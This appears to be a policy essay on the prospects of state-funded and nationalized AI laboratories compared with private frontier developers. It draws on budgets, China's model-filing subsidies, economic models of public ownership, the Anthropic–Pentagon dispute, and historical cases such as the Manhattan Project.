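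Experiments also need chips, so a public laboratory that waits for time on a shared supercomputer would gain less from an assistant that produces ideas faster. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. But *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks, so outsiders can't check how strong that finding is.

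### What a laboratory loses with only released models

A new public laboratory could use AI in its research from the first day, either by renting the strongest released models or by running an open-weight model on its own machine. It could also improve how it used them. *The State of AI Report 2026* (Benaich, 2026) describes a study in which changing the tools, context and feedback given to Z.AI's open-weight GLM-5.1 raised its success rate on 100 coding tasks from 52.5% to 65.5%, without further training.

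A public laboratory that relies on released models would work with weaker ones than the leaders use internally. Anthropic reports that the length of task a model can reliably complete has been doubling about every four months. At that rate, if a company uses a model internally for four months before releasing it, the laboratory can give its models tasks only half as long as the company can. The delay also hides how fast the leaders are moving. Data from unreleased models show that progress has accelerated, but Mowshowitz observes that someone looking only at public models could still argue that, apart from one jump, it had not.

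A supplier can also withdraw access. According to jhallard, staff at xAI wrote software with Claude through Cursor until Anthropic cut them off. Anthropic would have little reason to treat a state-owned competitor better. Open-weight models avoid this risk, since nobody can recall a copy the laboratory has downloaded, but the best of them are months behind the frontier.

The laboratory would also lack knowledge of how to organize the work. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and described its aim as "removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". If the redacted information could do that, Anthropic's methods for using AI in research are worth protecting even from readers who can't see the models. A state could hire people who know some of these methods, but their knowledge would soon be out of date.

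A rich state could pay to run as many AI agents as a leading private developer. Anthropic had about 30,000 running at once on a single internal platform in August, and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describes OpenAI's internal spending on AI coding as soaring. But a state could not buy a model that is not for sale. The United States might compel an American company to provide one, while Switzerland and the United Arab Emirates have no such power over the leading developers.

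A weaker research loop keeps holding a new laboratory back, at least until its own models are about as good as the leaders'. A government that took over a frontier laboratory would have its internal models from the start, along with the people who know how to use them, if they stayed. How much the weaker loop hurts a new laboratory depends on what limits research. If the main limit is chips for experiments, a rich state could buy enough to make up for somewhat weaker AI assistants. If the main limit is the quality of the assistants, every month's delay in getting better ones would put the laboratory further behind, even with an unlimited budget.

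## Political direction and unstable budgets

Political direction means that officials choose a laboratory's goals, methods, sites or staff for reasons other than capability. A state laboratory would answer to officials even if its budget were unlimited. They might put its data center in a region that needs jobs, appoint a loyal director over a better one, or insist on a method because a minister has praised it. Lockwood, the supercomputing specialist, complains that politics decides where the American government builds its data centers, while companies can look for space, power and cooling.

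Censorship may hold back Chinese AI as a whole, but it can't explain why China's public laboratories trail its private ones. China's filing rules apply to any provider whose service could shape public opinion or mobilize people, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026). Alibaba and DeepSeek work under the same content rules as a public laboratory with a chatbot, and they still build better models.

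Political direction differs from ordinary oversight, such as an auditor asking what a laboratory paid for its chips. A minister who tells the laboratory to buy them from a favored company is directing it. Duties that the founders announce at the start, like those on data and languages behind the Swiss model Apertus, also take priority over capability, but researchers can plan around them more easily than around goals that change with each minister.

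Politics could hold a laboratory back in four ways: officials reward what they can count, budgets change with governments, failing projects continue, and fear of public failure discourages risky projects.

### Rewarding what officials can count

Officials can count AI models even when they can't judge their quality, and dozens of Chinese cities pay developers 500,000 to 5 million yuan for each generative AI model they file with regulators. Qian's registry study found that private companies dominate these filings. Qian also reports that Shanghai's Xuhui district raised its reward from 2 million yuan to 5 million between 2023 and 2025. Five million yuan is about $715,000, more than the $535,000 that MiniMax reported spending on rented chips to train its M1 model, though MiniMax's figure excludes the earlier pre-training.

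Local governments then cite the number of filings as a sign of innovation. *拼抢新赛道!2026年各地拓展“人工智能+”有何新动向?* (2026), a review of local government reports by the Chinese news site Huanqiu, lists Beijing's first place in filed models among the city's achievements for 2025. In the autumn of 2025, Xuhui's industrial development office budgeted 1.25 million yuan for consultants to help local companies with the filing paperwork. The tender requires at least 40 coaching sessions on filing but sets no target for model quality. That is reasonable for a compliance contract, but it shows how easily the number of filings can become the goal.

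Patents are an earlier example. *Haste Makes Waste*, a study of Chinese innovation policy, documents that central and local governments have set targets for the number of patents since the mid-2000s and offered large subsidies to reach them. Inventors can meet these targets with trivial patents, just as a company can file a lightly modified copy of someone else's model.

Some local rules are better designed. Chongqing's software policy pays 500,000 yuan only for a company's first filing. A draft policy for Beijing's sub-center offers up to 1 million yuan if the model works well in practice. Longgang district in Shenzhen pays each company at most 2 million yuan a year for filings but up to 20 million toward computing power, which is more likely to produce a good model.

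The rewards are better evidence about officials than about state-funded laboratories, because most of the companies that file are private. Even a reward of 5 million yuan is only about 0.3% of what Z.AI spent on research compute in a year, so it is unlikely to change what a leading developer builds. A similar reward could have more influence on a public institute whose director owes the job to the officials who count the filings.

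Private developers also try to score well on metrics. In April 2025 Meta entered a specially tuned version of Llama 4 in a popular chatbot ranking and released a different version to the public. jhallard describes the whole frontier as "reliant on imperfect benchmarks". But developers who tried the released Llama 4 could see within days that it was disappointing. They were free to use another model, a form of correction that a city counting filings does not get.

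### Money that changes with governments

US federal budgets for AI research have fallen far short of what official advisers recommended. In 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had set up, called for doubling federal spending on non-defense AI research every year, to reach $16 billion in fiscal 2025 and $32 billion in 2026. Actual spending in fiscal 2025 was roughly $3.3 billion, according to *Innovation Lightbulb*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS. Anthropic now spends three times that amount on compute and infrastructure in one quarter.

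This is evidence of low budgets, which a government could raise, more than of unstable ones. Lockwood argues that swings of 8% in American science funding damage partnerships with companies and make it harder to keep good staff. An 8% cut would have little direct effect on a model. Under the equation Mertens and colleagues fitted to test scores, 8% less compute would lower a score of 50% to about 49%. The greater harm comes from not knowing what next year's budget will be. In May 2025 the White House asked Congress to cut the National Science Foundation's budget by more than half. Congress eventually kept most of the money, but for months nobody at the foundation could safely have signed a long contract for chips or promised a researcher five years of work.

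Britain is a clearer case of a project that changed with the government. In October 2023 a Conservative government chose Edinburgh as the site of a new national supercomputer, at a cost of about £800 million. Labour won the election the following July, shelved the machine in August, and revived it in June 2025 with up to £750 million. In the ten months the project was shelved, the compute used to train frontier models would have increased almost fourfold at its usual rate of growth.

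Private money can disappear even faster, as it did when Stability AI ran short of cash. But a company that loses one investor can look for another, which a public laboratory usually can't do because its money comes from a single government.

### Failing projects and the soft budget constraint

The Hungarian economist János Kornai coined the term "soft budget constraint" in the late 1970s to describe state companies whose losses the government always covered. Managers who expected a rescue had little reason to control costs or abandon bad projects.

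Suppose a ministry gives its laboratory $500 million to train a model, and the result is poor. The director says another $300 million would produce something worth $400 million. The first $500 million is already spent, so the sensible choice is to pay, which leaves the ministry $100 million better off than stopping. But the country has then spent $800 million on a model worth half that. If the director had known the ministry would refuse more money, the laboratory might never have proposed a doubtful project.

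Private investors face the same temptation, but they can resist it more easily because they invest in stages and have other companies to fund. Aleph Alpha, for example, gave up on large general models within a year of its big funding round. A ministry that had promised voters a national champion would have found that harder.

There is no clear example of a failing project at a state-funded AI laboratory surviving on public money. The institute behind Abu Dhabi's Falcon models has lost ground, but it moved to smaller models instead of spending heavily on Falcon-180B. Companies also keep expensive failures going. Meta has lost more than $70 billion on its virtual-reality division since 2020, and its founder controls enough votes to keep funding it for as long as he likes. A company can also expect a rescue without being state-owned. In jhallard's thought experiment about growing government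 control of Anthropic, the company's financial troubles threaten its suppliers and investors, so the state underwrites its loans and guarantees its payments for computing power. In return, the state demands board seats and more reporting.

Funding research through years of losses can also produce benefits. CSIS notes that American agencies funded early AI programs from the 1950s to the 1970s, including the first chatbot, and supported work on neural networks that companies later turned into products. Few investors would have waited that long. Lockwood, a critic of government AI laboratories, quotes a study crediting government-funded research with a quarter of business productivity growth since the Second World War. These benefits mostly reached private companies, so a state can be an excellent sponsor of research without owning a leading laboratory.

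### Fear of public failure

A soft budget can also make a laboratory too cautious. Qian and Xu (1998), in *Innovation and Bureaucracy Under Soft and Hard Budget Constraints*, argue that a sponsor who can't credibly threaten to stop a bad project later will screen proposals more strictly at the start. (This is a different Qian from the author of the registry study.) The bureaucratic screening is a rational substitute for the missing threat, but it delays innovation and rejects some promising projects.

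If they are right, a minister can't make a laboratory bold just by abolishing its review committees, because the treasury would then pay for more bad projects and still be unable to stop them. Some of the projects that advance review rejects could be very important. jhallard writes that a laboratory's success depends partly on luck, and that some bets bring benefits for years, as OpenAI's early investment in reasoning models did.

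Officials also have personal reasons for caution. The US Department of Energy lent Tesla $465 million in 2010 and guaranteed a $535 million loan to Solyndra, a solar-panel maker. Tesla repaid early and became one of the most valuable companies in the world. Solyndra went bankrupt in 2011, which led to congressional hearings and attack ads in the next presidential election. An official who approves both loans gets far more blame for Solyndra than credit for Tesla. A venture capitalist who had invested in both companies would have been delighted, because the gains on Tesla would have far exceeded the loss on Solyndra.

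State laboratories don't avoid every kind of risk, though. Some Chinese institutes have rejected the method that made DeepSeek and Alibaba successful.

### China's other routes to general AI

*Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2025) collects statements by leading scientists at China's AI institutes. The most outspoken is Zhu Songchun, a former UCLA professor who founded the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI), which is separate from the Beijing Academy of AI. He argues that adding parameters to existing models can't produce general intelligence, and compares China's work on language models to climbing Mount Everest when the goal is the moon. BIGAI pursues embodied AI, which learns by acting in a real or simulated environment. At the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation, Zeng Yi is working on networks that imitate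 the timing of signals between brain cells.

*Wuhan's AI Development* (Hannas, Chang and Chou, 2025) describes a large trial of the embodied approach. An institute led by Peking University, with Zhu as chief scientist, is building a "large-scale social simulator" in Wuhan, a virtual society of millions of people. It draws on data about individuals, groups and public services. The AI is meant to learn from simulated human activity while helping officials manage the city, for instance by monitoring how its population moves. The developers also want to give the AI values that suit the Communist Party.

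The Wuhan project's goals are political, but it is less clear that politics determined its method. Zhu founded BIGAI because he already believed that language models were a dead end, and the state then funded his approach. Hannas and colleagues suggest that officials may also like the alternative because large language models are hard to censor, but this is their inference. The government hasn't turned against language models. In May 2023, Beijing's city government issued a plan with five items on general AI technology, of which four concern large models and one calls for "new paths".

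The Institute of Automation also trains its own large model, Zidong Taichu. The Wuhan center that hosts it had a capacity of 400 petaflops, or 4 × 10¹⁷ operations per second, in September 2024. If the center counts operations in the usual way for AI, that equals the peak speed of about 400 of the chips used to train Apertus, a tenth of the total used. The model's developers may have had more machines elsewhere, but a shortage of compute could explain its modest standing even if politics played no part.

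Doubts about language models also exist outside state institutes. Tang Jie, the co-founder of Z.AI, has argued that human-level AI needs models "embodied in the world". But he also said that scaling up still had a long way to go, and his company kept building larger language models that it could sell. BIGAI did not need customers. It could also work on a problem without an agreed test or deadline, and Zhu has designed his own test of general AI, which includes a system's values. If a public laboratory releases a weak chatbot, anyone can compare it with DeepSeek's the next day, whereas failure in embodied AI may go unnoticed for a decade. The fear of embarrassment that discourages a large training run may therefore make an untested theory attractive.

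Hannas and colleagues think China's directed approach could beat a Western one that chases quick profits. They compare it to the solar panel industry, where early state support helped China win at least 75% of world production. But solar panels already worked and China had to make them cheaper and better, whereas nobody has yet shown that embodied learning leads to general AI.

Their case against language models has also weakened. In January 2025 they wrote that these models had no explicit mechanism for reasoning. DeepSeek released its R1 reasoning model the same month, and Claude now writes most of Anthropic's code. Embodied learning may still prove essential for robots, or for abilities that models can't learn from text. So far, the state institutes that pursued it have fallen further behind on the tasks that language models do well.

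### An economic model of public ownership

Hart, Shleifer and Vishny (1997), in *The Proper Scope of Government*, explain why public managers might innovate less even when politicians have only good intentions. They were thinking mainly of prisons. In their model, the government wants a service and either employs a manager to run the facility or pays a private manager who owns it. The manager can spend effort e on cutting costs and effort i on improving quality. The benefit to society, B, and the running cost, C, are then

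B = B₀ − b(e) + β(i)

C = C₀ − c(e)

B₀ and C₀ are the starting values. Cost-cutting saves c(e) but reduces quality by b(e), and β(i) is the value of quality improvements minus their cost. The contract can't specify these changes in advance, so the owner decides whether to allow them. A private owner can cut costs without permission but has to negotiate with the government to get paid for better quality, and the two sides split the gain equally.

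A public manager needs permission for everything, and the government can hire someone else to carry out part of the manager's idea. The government can't get a share λ of the gain, between 0 and 1, without the manager. The manager therefore receives only half of that share, or λ/2 of the gain.

For example, suppose β(i) = 20√i, in millions of dollars, and λ = 0.5. A manager adds effort until another dollar's worth brings a personal return of exactly one dollar.

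| Case | Manager's share of the gain | Effort on quality | Value of improvements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social ideal | All | $100 million | $200 million |
| Private owner | One half | $25 million | $100 million |
| Public manager | One quarter | $6.25 million | $50 million |

Public ownership has an advantage when cutting costs does serious harm, because a private owner ignores that harm. For example, a private AI company might skip safety tests to save money.

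The assumption of incomplete contracts fits an AI laboratory very well, since nobody can specify next year's best AI system in a contract. However, the government is the only customer in the economic model, while Anthropic and OpenAI have millions. Hart and colleagues show that competition for customers who can judge quality would give a private supplier ideal incentives, so the economic model probably understates the private advantage on this point.

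The assumption that staff can be replaced is more doubtful. jhallard thinks a handful of specific researchers can determine whether a laboratory is at the frontier. For them λ may be close to 1, in which case the model predicts equal effort on quality under public and private ownership. But most ideas end up in shared code that colleagues can use, which lowers λ. *Soft Budget Constraints and the Property Rights Theory of Ownership*, a reply to Hart and colleagues, drops the assumption that public managers are easier to replace. It attributes their weak incentives to their lack of control and to the government's softer budgets.

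The model also assumes that the private manager is the owner. Most researchers at a frontier company own only a few shares, and Hart and colleagues concede that a hired manager who must share the gains with shareholders as well as the government may innovate less. The model therefore gives a good reason to expect weaker incentives in a state laboratory, but it doesn't estimate how much weaker they would be.

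Hart and colleagues favor private companies for designing weapons, where innovation matters a great deal and the buyer can test the result. They would keep the armed forces public, because a private owner could threaten the government in an emergency. A state that sees advanced AI as more like an army than a weapons factory might accept slower progress in exchange for control.

### Would a charter or an endowment help?

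An arm's-length charter is a law or contract that lets a laboratory's own board choose its projects, staff and sites. In the model, the right to decide how a facility is used matters more than legal ownership. If a government owns a prison but sells a company the right to run it for some years, the company has an owner's incentives during that period. The contractors that run American national laboratories have a weaker version of this right because the Department of Energy sets their missions.

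Britain has gone further with the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, which funds high-risk research. The law that created it in 2022 directs it to tolerate failure, exempts it from freedom-of-information requests and prevents ministers from dissolving it for ten years. A similar charter could stop officials from choosing a frontier laboratory's methods or counting its filings, and could make its directors less afraid of a failed experiment. But the agency's initial £800 million would cover about a tenth of Anthropic's compute and infrastructure bill for one quarter. Parliament may not give the same independence to a laboratory that spends tens of billions a year.

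A large enough multi-year endowment would protect a laboratory from annual budget fights. But if the cost of frontier compute keeps rising at its recent rate, even $100 billion would last only about two years.

Later governments can also take back funding. In 2025 the US Commerce Department moved to recover up to $7.4 billion that the previous administration had set aside for Natcast, a nonprofit that was supposed to run a national semiconductor research center. A better legal design might have protected Natcast, but no legislature can fully prevent later ones from reversing its decisions.

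The soft budget constraint is the hardest of these problems to remove, because a promise of steady funding weakens the threat to stop paying for failure. A government could release the endowment in stages and let outside investors or independent experts decide whether the laboratory had earned the next payment, but it would have to let the laboratory run out of money if they refused. The more important the laboratory was to national security, the less its managers would believe the government would do so.

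## What changes when a state takes over a frontier laboratory

Every state-funded AI laboratory so far has started well behind the private leaders. A government that took over Anthropic or OpenAI would start ahead, so today's public laboratories are imperfect evidence of how a nationalized frontier laboratory would perform. The main difficulty for such a laboratory would be keeping what it already had.

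jhallard, the blogger who worked at a frontier laboratory, thinks the government would lose most of it. The argument grew out of a dispute in February 2026 between Anthropic and the US Department of War. The department wanted to use Anthropic's Claude models for any lawful purpose, while the company's terms ruled out autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. On February 24 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to drop these limits, and it refused two days later, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026). The department had also threatened to use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private industry for national defense. In March Hegseth instead declared Anthropic a supply chain risk and excluded its products from military systems.

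An appeals court upheld that decision by two votes to one in September (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). A month earlier, another federal court had struck down a parallel designation and blocked President Trump's government-wide ban on Anthropic. That ruling was still in force in late September (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026). Anthropic has since asked the appeals court to reconsider (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*).

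### Why coercion might defeat itself

jhallard's argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Much of the knowledge that keeps a laboratory at the frontier is tacit, meaning that people have it but haven't written it down.
2. The people who have it can leave.
3. Coercion makes them leave or work more slowly.
4. Investors and customers follow them.
5. Therefore, the state ends up controlling a laboratory that no longer leads.

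In jhallard's thought experiment, the government first demands an older Claude model without restrictions, then the newest one, and finally a version retrained to stop refusing military requests. Anthropic loses the legal fight and complies. But the retraining takes twice as long as usual, because employees stop working late and start writing memos to protect themselves. Three or four senior people leave within a month, probably starting with alignment researchers, who work on making models behave as intended. Each departure forces a reorganization that slows everyone else. Investors worry that the government will take the company's technology, the shares fall, and people who joined for the money leave too. Customers notice that the model is falling behind and switch to another when their contracts expire.

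jhallard calls this a simplified scenario and expects many of the details to be wrong. The premises can still be compared with real events.

### Can a state seize what researchers know?

A state can lose tacit knowledge even when it owns everything else, as the US did with a nuclear weapons material called Fogbank. In the 2000s the government needed Fogbank to refurbish an old warhead, but the government-owned plant in Tennessee that made it had stopped around 1989 and had kept few records, and almost everyone who knew the process had left. Engineers built a new facility and followed the old process, but the product wasn't good enough. They eventually discovered that an impurity in the original ingredients was essential, and that modern cleaning methods removed it. The original workers had never known that it mattered. Recovering the process took years and tens of millions of dollars.

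A government that seized a frontier AI laboratory would get its models, code, past experimental results and years of internal messages. It would also get the records of the laboratory's AI agents, which log their work more thoroughly than people do. This would probably be enough to run the current model and train another much like it.

Staying at the frontier also requires deciding what to try next, and a government can't work that out from the laboratory's records if, as jhallard reports, even the researchers often can't explain their results. The premise about tacit knowledge therefore applies more strongly to a government that wants to stay at the frontier than to one that would be content with the model it had seized.

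### Would the researchers leave?

OpenAI's staff have already shown how quickly they could leave. In November 2023 the board of the nonprofit that controlled the company used its legal right to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman. Within days, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to move to Microsoft, and Altman was back less than a week after his dismissal. The threat was credible because Microsoft had offered the employees jobs and had the chips they would need.

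A government could make it harder for researchers to leave. If it took over every American frontier laboratory, or decided which companies could buy chips, they would have few places to go except abroad. It could also pressure the many employees who depend on visas, though jhallard warns that this might do more damage than seizing data centers.

It is less certain whether coercion would make many people want to leave. In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees signed a petition against Project Maven, a military contract to analyze drone video, but only about a dozen reportedly resigned. Google then decided not to renew the contract, so nobody found out how many more would have left. A dozen resignations could still hurt a laboratory if they included the three or four people in jhallard's scenario.

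The Anthropic dispute also gives only weak support to the idea that researchers refuse to work for the state. The Cairo Review reports that Anthropic has embedded engineers in the National Security Agency to help with cyber operations against China. The company objected to two uses of its models, not to all military work, and a government that accepted those limits might keep most of the staff. Anthropic's research also did not visibly slow after the dispute. METR judged in October that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before. But employees and managers were on the same side in that dispute, and a takeover would put the government in the managers' place.

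China's behavior supports jhallard's argument more clearly. Beijing has much more power over its companies than Washington has, and could take over DeepSeek or Moonshot with little legal difficulty, but it has preferred to guide them through licensing, state purchasing and access to computing power. The Cairo Review notes that Chinese policy documents stress attracting talent, reforming pay and letting people move between companies and institutes, which suggests that officials know they can't get the best model just by ordering researchers to produce it.

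### Would investors and customers follow?

Anthropic says the supply chain designation has cost it billions of dollars in business. Yet the growth rates Nolan reports imply that its third-quarter revenue was about 3.6 times its revenue in the first quarter, when the dispute began. Investors valued the company at $965 billion in May, two months after the designation.

Anthropic's growth slowed in the third quarter and it returned to an operating loss, but the dispute probably wasn't the main reason. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, mentions stronger competition from OpenAI, unpopular versions of Anthropic's Opus model, concerns about how long the company keeps Fable users' data, and possibly a seasonal dip. In October Anthropic still had $131 billion of the $141 billion it had raised.

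So far, investors and customers haven't acted as jhallard described. This is a mild test, because the department stopped buying from Anthropic but never took control of it. A bank in Frankfurt may accept an AI supplier that is in a legal fight with the American military but object to one that the military owns.

Smaller interventions could also worry foreign customers. By June 2026 the US government had temporarily restricted access to Claude Fable 5 because it believed someone had found a way around the model's safeguards. The Cairo Review argues that such episodes make Chinese open-weight models more attractive abroad, since Washington can't change or delay access to them.

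A state could replace the investors much more easily than the customers. Suppose the United States bought Anthropic at its May valuation and borrowed the money at 4% interest. The interest would be

0.04 × $965 billion ≈ $39 billion a year

which is about as much as the company now spends on compute. If half the customers then left, the government would also have to replace roughly $34 billion a year in revenue. These are large sums, but the federal government spends about $7 trillion a year. It might also pay much less, for example by buying only enough votes to control the company.

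### How much slower could a seized laboratory be?

jhallard's conclusion also depends on who is left to overtake the laboratory. If the government took over only one company, its American rivals would be weeks or months behind, so even a modest slowdown would cost it the lead. The government would then control the second- or third-best laboratory and might feel obliged to take over the best one too.

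If it took over all of them, the nearest competitors would be Chinese. jhallard put the American lead at about seven months in early 2026. If the nationalized laboratory worked at half its former speed and the Chinese companies kept to theirs, they would gain half a month every month and draw level after

7 / (1 − 0.5) = 14 months

The real figure would probably be somewhat higher, because Chinese developers save time by learning from the leaders' models and would have less to learn from a slower leader. But a government that had nationalized its laboratories to stay ahead of China would still have narrowed its lead.

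### If AI does the research

jhallard concedes that automation could undermine the whole argument. A laboratory that depends on 200 irreplaceable researchers is hard to coerce, whereas one with 15 executives overseeing automated research would look more like an ordinary defense contractor. Governments have long experience with executives. They can replace them, put officials on the board or hold them personally liable. jhallard thinks the most likely outcome in the long run may be that the state simply waits until the laboratories need fewer people.

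Frontier laboratories still need many of their researchers. Claude led about a quarter of Anthropic's research and development work in August by the company's own measure, and people still choose most of the research goals. If automation spreads unevenly, the remaining researchers could become harder to replace. jhallard thinks the last 50 people at a laboratory might keep their bargaining power indefinitely.

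The AI agents might not be fully obedient either. In jhallard's thought experiment, Claude refuses to help with automated killing, and the refusals are built into its weights. A government could have the model retrained, but jhallard expects the alignment researchers, who know best how to do that, to leave first. This part of the scenario is speculative, since a few cooperative experts might be enough to retrain the model.

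### Why the Manhattan Project worked

The Manhattan Project is the best-known case of a state leading the world in a new technology. In September 1942, the US Army put General Leslie Groves in charge of building an atomic bomb, and the project tested one 34 months later. It cost about $2 billion and took around 0.4% of American GDP in its most expensive year. The same share of GDP today would be roughly $125 billion, five or six times what a state might need each year for the compute to develop frontier models.

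The Manhattan Project had a clear target. In 1944, measurements showed that the first design for a plutonium bomb would not work. Nobody could defend it by some other standard, so the Los Alamos laboratory in New Mexico reorganized within weeks around a different design. A working bomb in 1945 was still what the government had asked for in 1942, whereas an AI laboratory that took three years to match today's best model would by then be far behind.

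No private company was building a bomb, so none could hire away the project's physicists with higher pay. Groves also obtained the highest priority for scarce materials within days of his appointment, and he borrowed about 14,000 tons of silver from the Treasury to make electromagnets. Only a few members of Congress knew what the money was for. Groves could therefore pay for several ways of producing bomb material at once without having to justify the ones that did poorly.

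The scientists at Los Alamos had a strong reason to stay, because most feared that Germany would build a bomb first, and many had fled Nazi Europe. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, left in late 1944 after learning that the Germans had given up. Oppenheimer, the laboratory's director, and many others left soon after the war. They were loyal to a particular purpose, and that loyalty did not automatically extend to whatever the government wanted next.

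Even then, the army had to give up some control. It had planned to commission the Los Alamos scientists as officers, but the physicists Isidor Rabi and Robert Bacher objected, and the laboratory stayed civilian under the University of California. Oppenheimer also held weekly meetings where scientists could discuss one another's work, although Groves preferred to keep the teams apart. This supports jhallard's view that researchers can't simply be commanded, but it also shows that a government can adapt, at least during a war.

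A government could recreate the exemptions for AI, and a serious international crisis might provide the sense of mission. But the government can't keep the goal from changing. Whether it would face private rivals depends on how many laboratories it took over.

The Human Genome Project suggests that a public project can survive private competition if its target is fixed. The American government and its partners began sequencing human DNA in 1990. They expected the work to take 15 years and had the advantage of knowing exactly what would count as finishing it. In 1998 a company called Celera announced that it would finish in three years. Celera had the advantage of using the public project's data, but the public project sped up, and the two announced their first drafts together in June 2000.

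### Laboratories that the state owns and others run

Contractors run most American national laboratories, an arrangement inherited from the Manhattan Project. DuPont built and ran the plutonium plant at Hanford in Washington State for a fee of one dollar. From 1949, AT&T ran the Sandia weapons laboratory without profit for more than four decades.

This arrangement lets a government replace a laboratory's management without having to recruit a new staff, which is an advantage in a takeover. In 2006, after a series of security problems, the Department of Energy replaced the University of California as sole manager of Los Alamos with a company that the university shared with private firms. Most of the staff kept the same jobs under the new employer.

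Government laboratories have mostly led in fields where the government is the only customer, so their success with nuclear weapons doesn't show that they could beat companies that sell to millions of people. They can also lose tacit knowledge. At a Tennessee plant run by private contractors, for example, staff no longer knew how to make Fogbank, a material used in nuclear warheads.

*The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* covers a forecasting workshop and a dataset of 35 past American innovations. It counts a project as government-led if the government decided whether to start and stop development and acquired the result. By this definition, the government led 78% of very expensive projects and 63% of ambitious scientific and engineering ones, but only 23% of important past AI developments. The most common forms were consortia and private contracts.

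The dataset shows that governments often lead large technical projects, but not how often those projects succeed, because it lists only technologies that someone eventually built. A list that included abandoned projects would be a better guide to the risk.

### Three ways to take control

A state that wanted control of a frontier laboratory could choose among three designs.

| Design | Closest American example | What the state controls | Who employs the researchers |
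|---|---|---|---|
| Direct state operation | Naval Research Laboratory | Chips, models and daily management | The government |
| State ownership with a private operator | Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory | Chips, models and mission | The operator |
| Private ownership under state control | Defense contractors such as Lockheed Martin | Certain uses, releases and security rules | The company |

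Running the laboratory directly gives the government the most control and makes jhallard's scenario most likely. Employees would lose their shares and get new managers at the same time, and officials would answer for every failed experiment. Exemptions from public pay rules could solve the pay problem, as they have at Britain's AI Security Institute, but the researchers would still work for a ministry they had not chosen.

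The government could buy the chips and models and hire the existing company to operate them. Researchers would keep their colleagues, managers and most of their pay. Their shares would be worth much less if the operator earned only a fixed fee, as national laboratory contractors generally do. The contract could instead let the operator sell access to the models and keep some of the revenue, which would also preserve its customers. But no national laboratory has a commercial business of that size, and the government and the company would have reason to fight over how to divide the chips between customers and the state's own work.

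The Cairo Review expects the United States to choose private ownership under state control and tighten that control gradually. The government has already taken early steps. A 2026 executive order set up a voluntary scheme that gives officials access to new models 30 days before release, and President Trump has shown interest in public stakes in the leading companies. An outright takeover would raise difficult questions about compensation, liability and constitutional rights.

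This design keeps the most of what made the laboratory successful, including its shares, customers and rivals, but it gives the government the least control, as the Department of War found when Anthropic refused its terms. jhallard expects officials to reward what they can easily see, such as compliance paperwork and willingness to agree, so the companies might compete to be the most convenient supplier. Strong commercial demand would limit this, because private customers would keep choosing the better model.

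Some critics reject all three designs. In R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Adam Thierer writes that revolutions in information technology always produce calls for central management or even public ownership, usually in the name of safety, security or jobs. This pattern is a reason to examine the present calls carefully, but it doesn't show that they are wrong about AI.

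The workshop's six professional forecasters and five policy experts also thought the more coercive designs unlikely. Assuming that someone in the United States built the first AI system able to speed up AI research tenfold by 2035, they gave an average chance of 34% that a government-led project would do it. That total included 14% for a consortium of several laboratories, 9% for a single private contractor, 4% each for a government laboratory and a nationalized company, and 3% for forcing a company to build the system. They were very uncertain, with an average range of 11% to 61% for the total, and three hours of discussion hardly changed their minds.

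In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes a partnership among the American government, its allies and leading companies. He compares private, national and allied projects on seven properties, which do not include the quality of the resulting model. Private projects rank last for legitimacy, security and safety but first for feasibility, while a national project ranks first for security. Belfield likens the partnership to the F-35 fighter program, which spread costs among allies and produced an advanced aircraft but is notorious for delays and overspending.

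### Countries with no leader to take over

Most governments have no frontier laboratory to nationalize. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025), published by Oxford's AI governance initiative, argues that some of these countries could reach the frontier by working together. It calls them "AI bridge powers" because they have useful researchers, data and computers, but not enough to compete alone. They would pool these resources in a few central facilities, under managers with real independence, and license the resulting models to their own industries.

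The blueprint avoids some weaknesses of existing public laboratories. It has a competitive goal, includes plans for business customers and would concentrate researchers instead of scattering them across every member country. Abecassis and colleagues also warn against slow decisions by consensus and against short-term funding. But the blueprint depends on several assumptions about compute, money and people.

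For computing power, Abecassis and colleagues rely heavily on five European "gigafactories", each with at least 100,000 advanced chips by 2027. If these were Nvidia Blackwell chips, 500,000 of them would equal about 1.15 million H100s, or two-thirds of what OpenAI alone had at the end of 2025. If OpenAI's capacity grew 2.5-fold a year, in line with worldwide chip sales, the five sites would have about a ninth as much by the end of 2027. Contributions from Canada, Japan or Britain would help. But the European Union had not chosen the sites when the blueprint appeared, and its largest existing public supercomputer, JUPITER, opened more than three years after its site was selected.

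The cost estimates have also aged badly. Abecassis and colleagues project that the largest training run will cost $6.6 billion in 2028, starting from $480 million in 2025 and assuming growth of 2.4-fold a year. At the more recent rate of 3.5-fold a year, the cost would be

$480 million × 3.5³ ≈ $21 billion

The blueprint projects that the largest computing cluster in 2028 will cost $20.6 billion. Anthropic already spends almost twice that on compute every year, although its spending includes serving customers. The blueprint acknowledges that leading laboratories carry out several large projects a year and that members would need to invest much more. The European commitments it cites, which total somewhat over €20 billion, would pay for about a year of frontier development at 2026 prices.

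One claim is that the partnership might "call home" many researchers, because 87 of the 100 most-cited people in machine learning come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. That count includes people who grew up in France or India but have worked in California for 20 years. Citation counts also favor influential papers, often old ones, and don't identify the engineers who know how to keep a huge training run going. The figure shows that the partnership could invite many people, but it is poor evidence that they would come.

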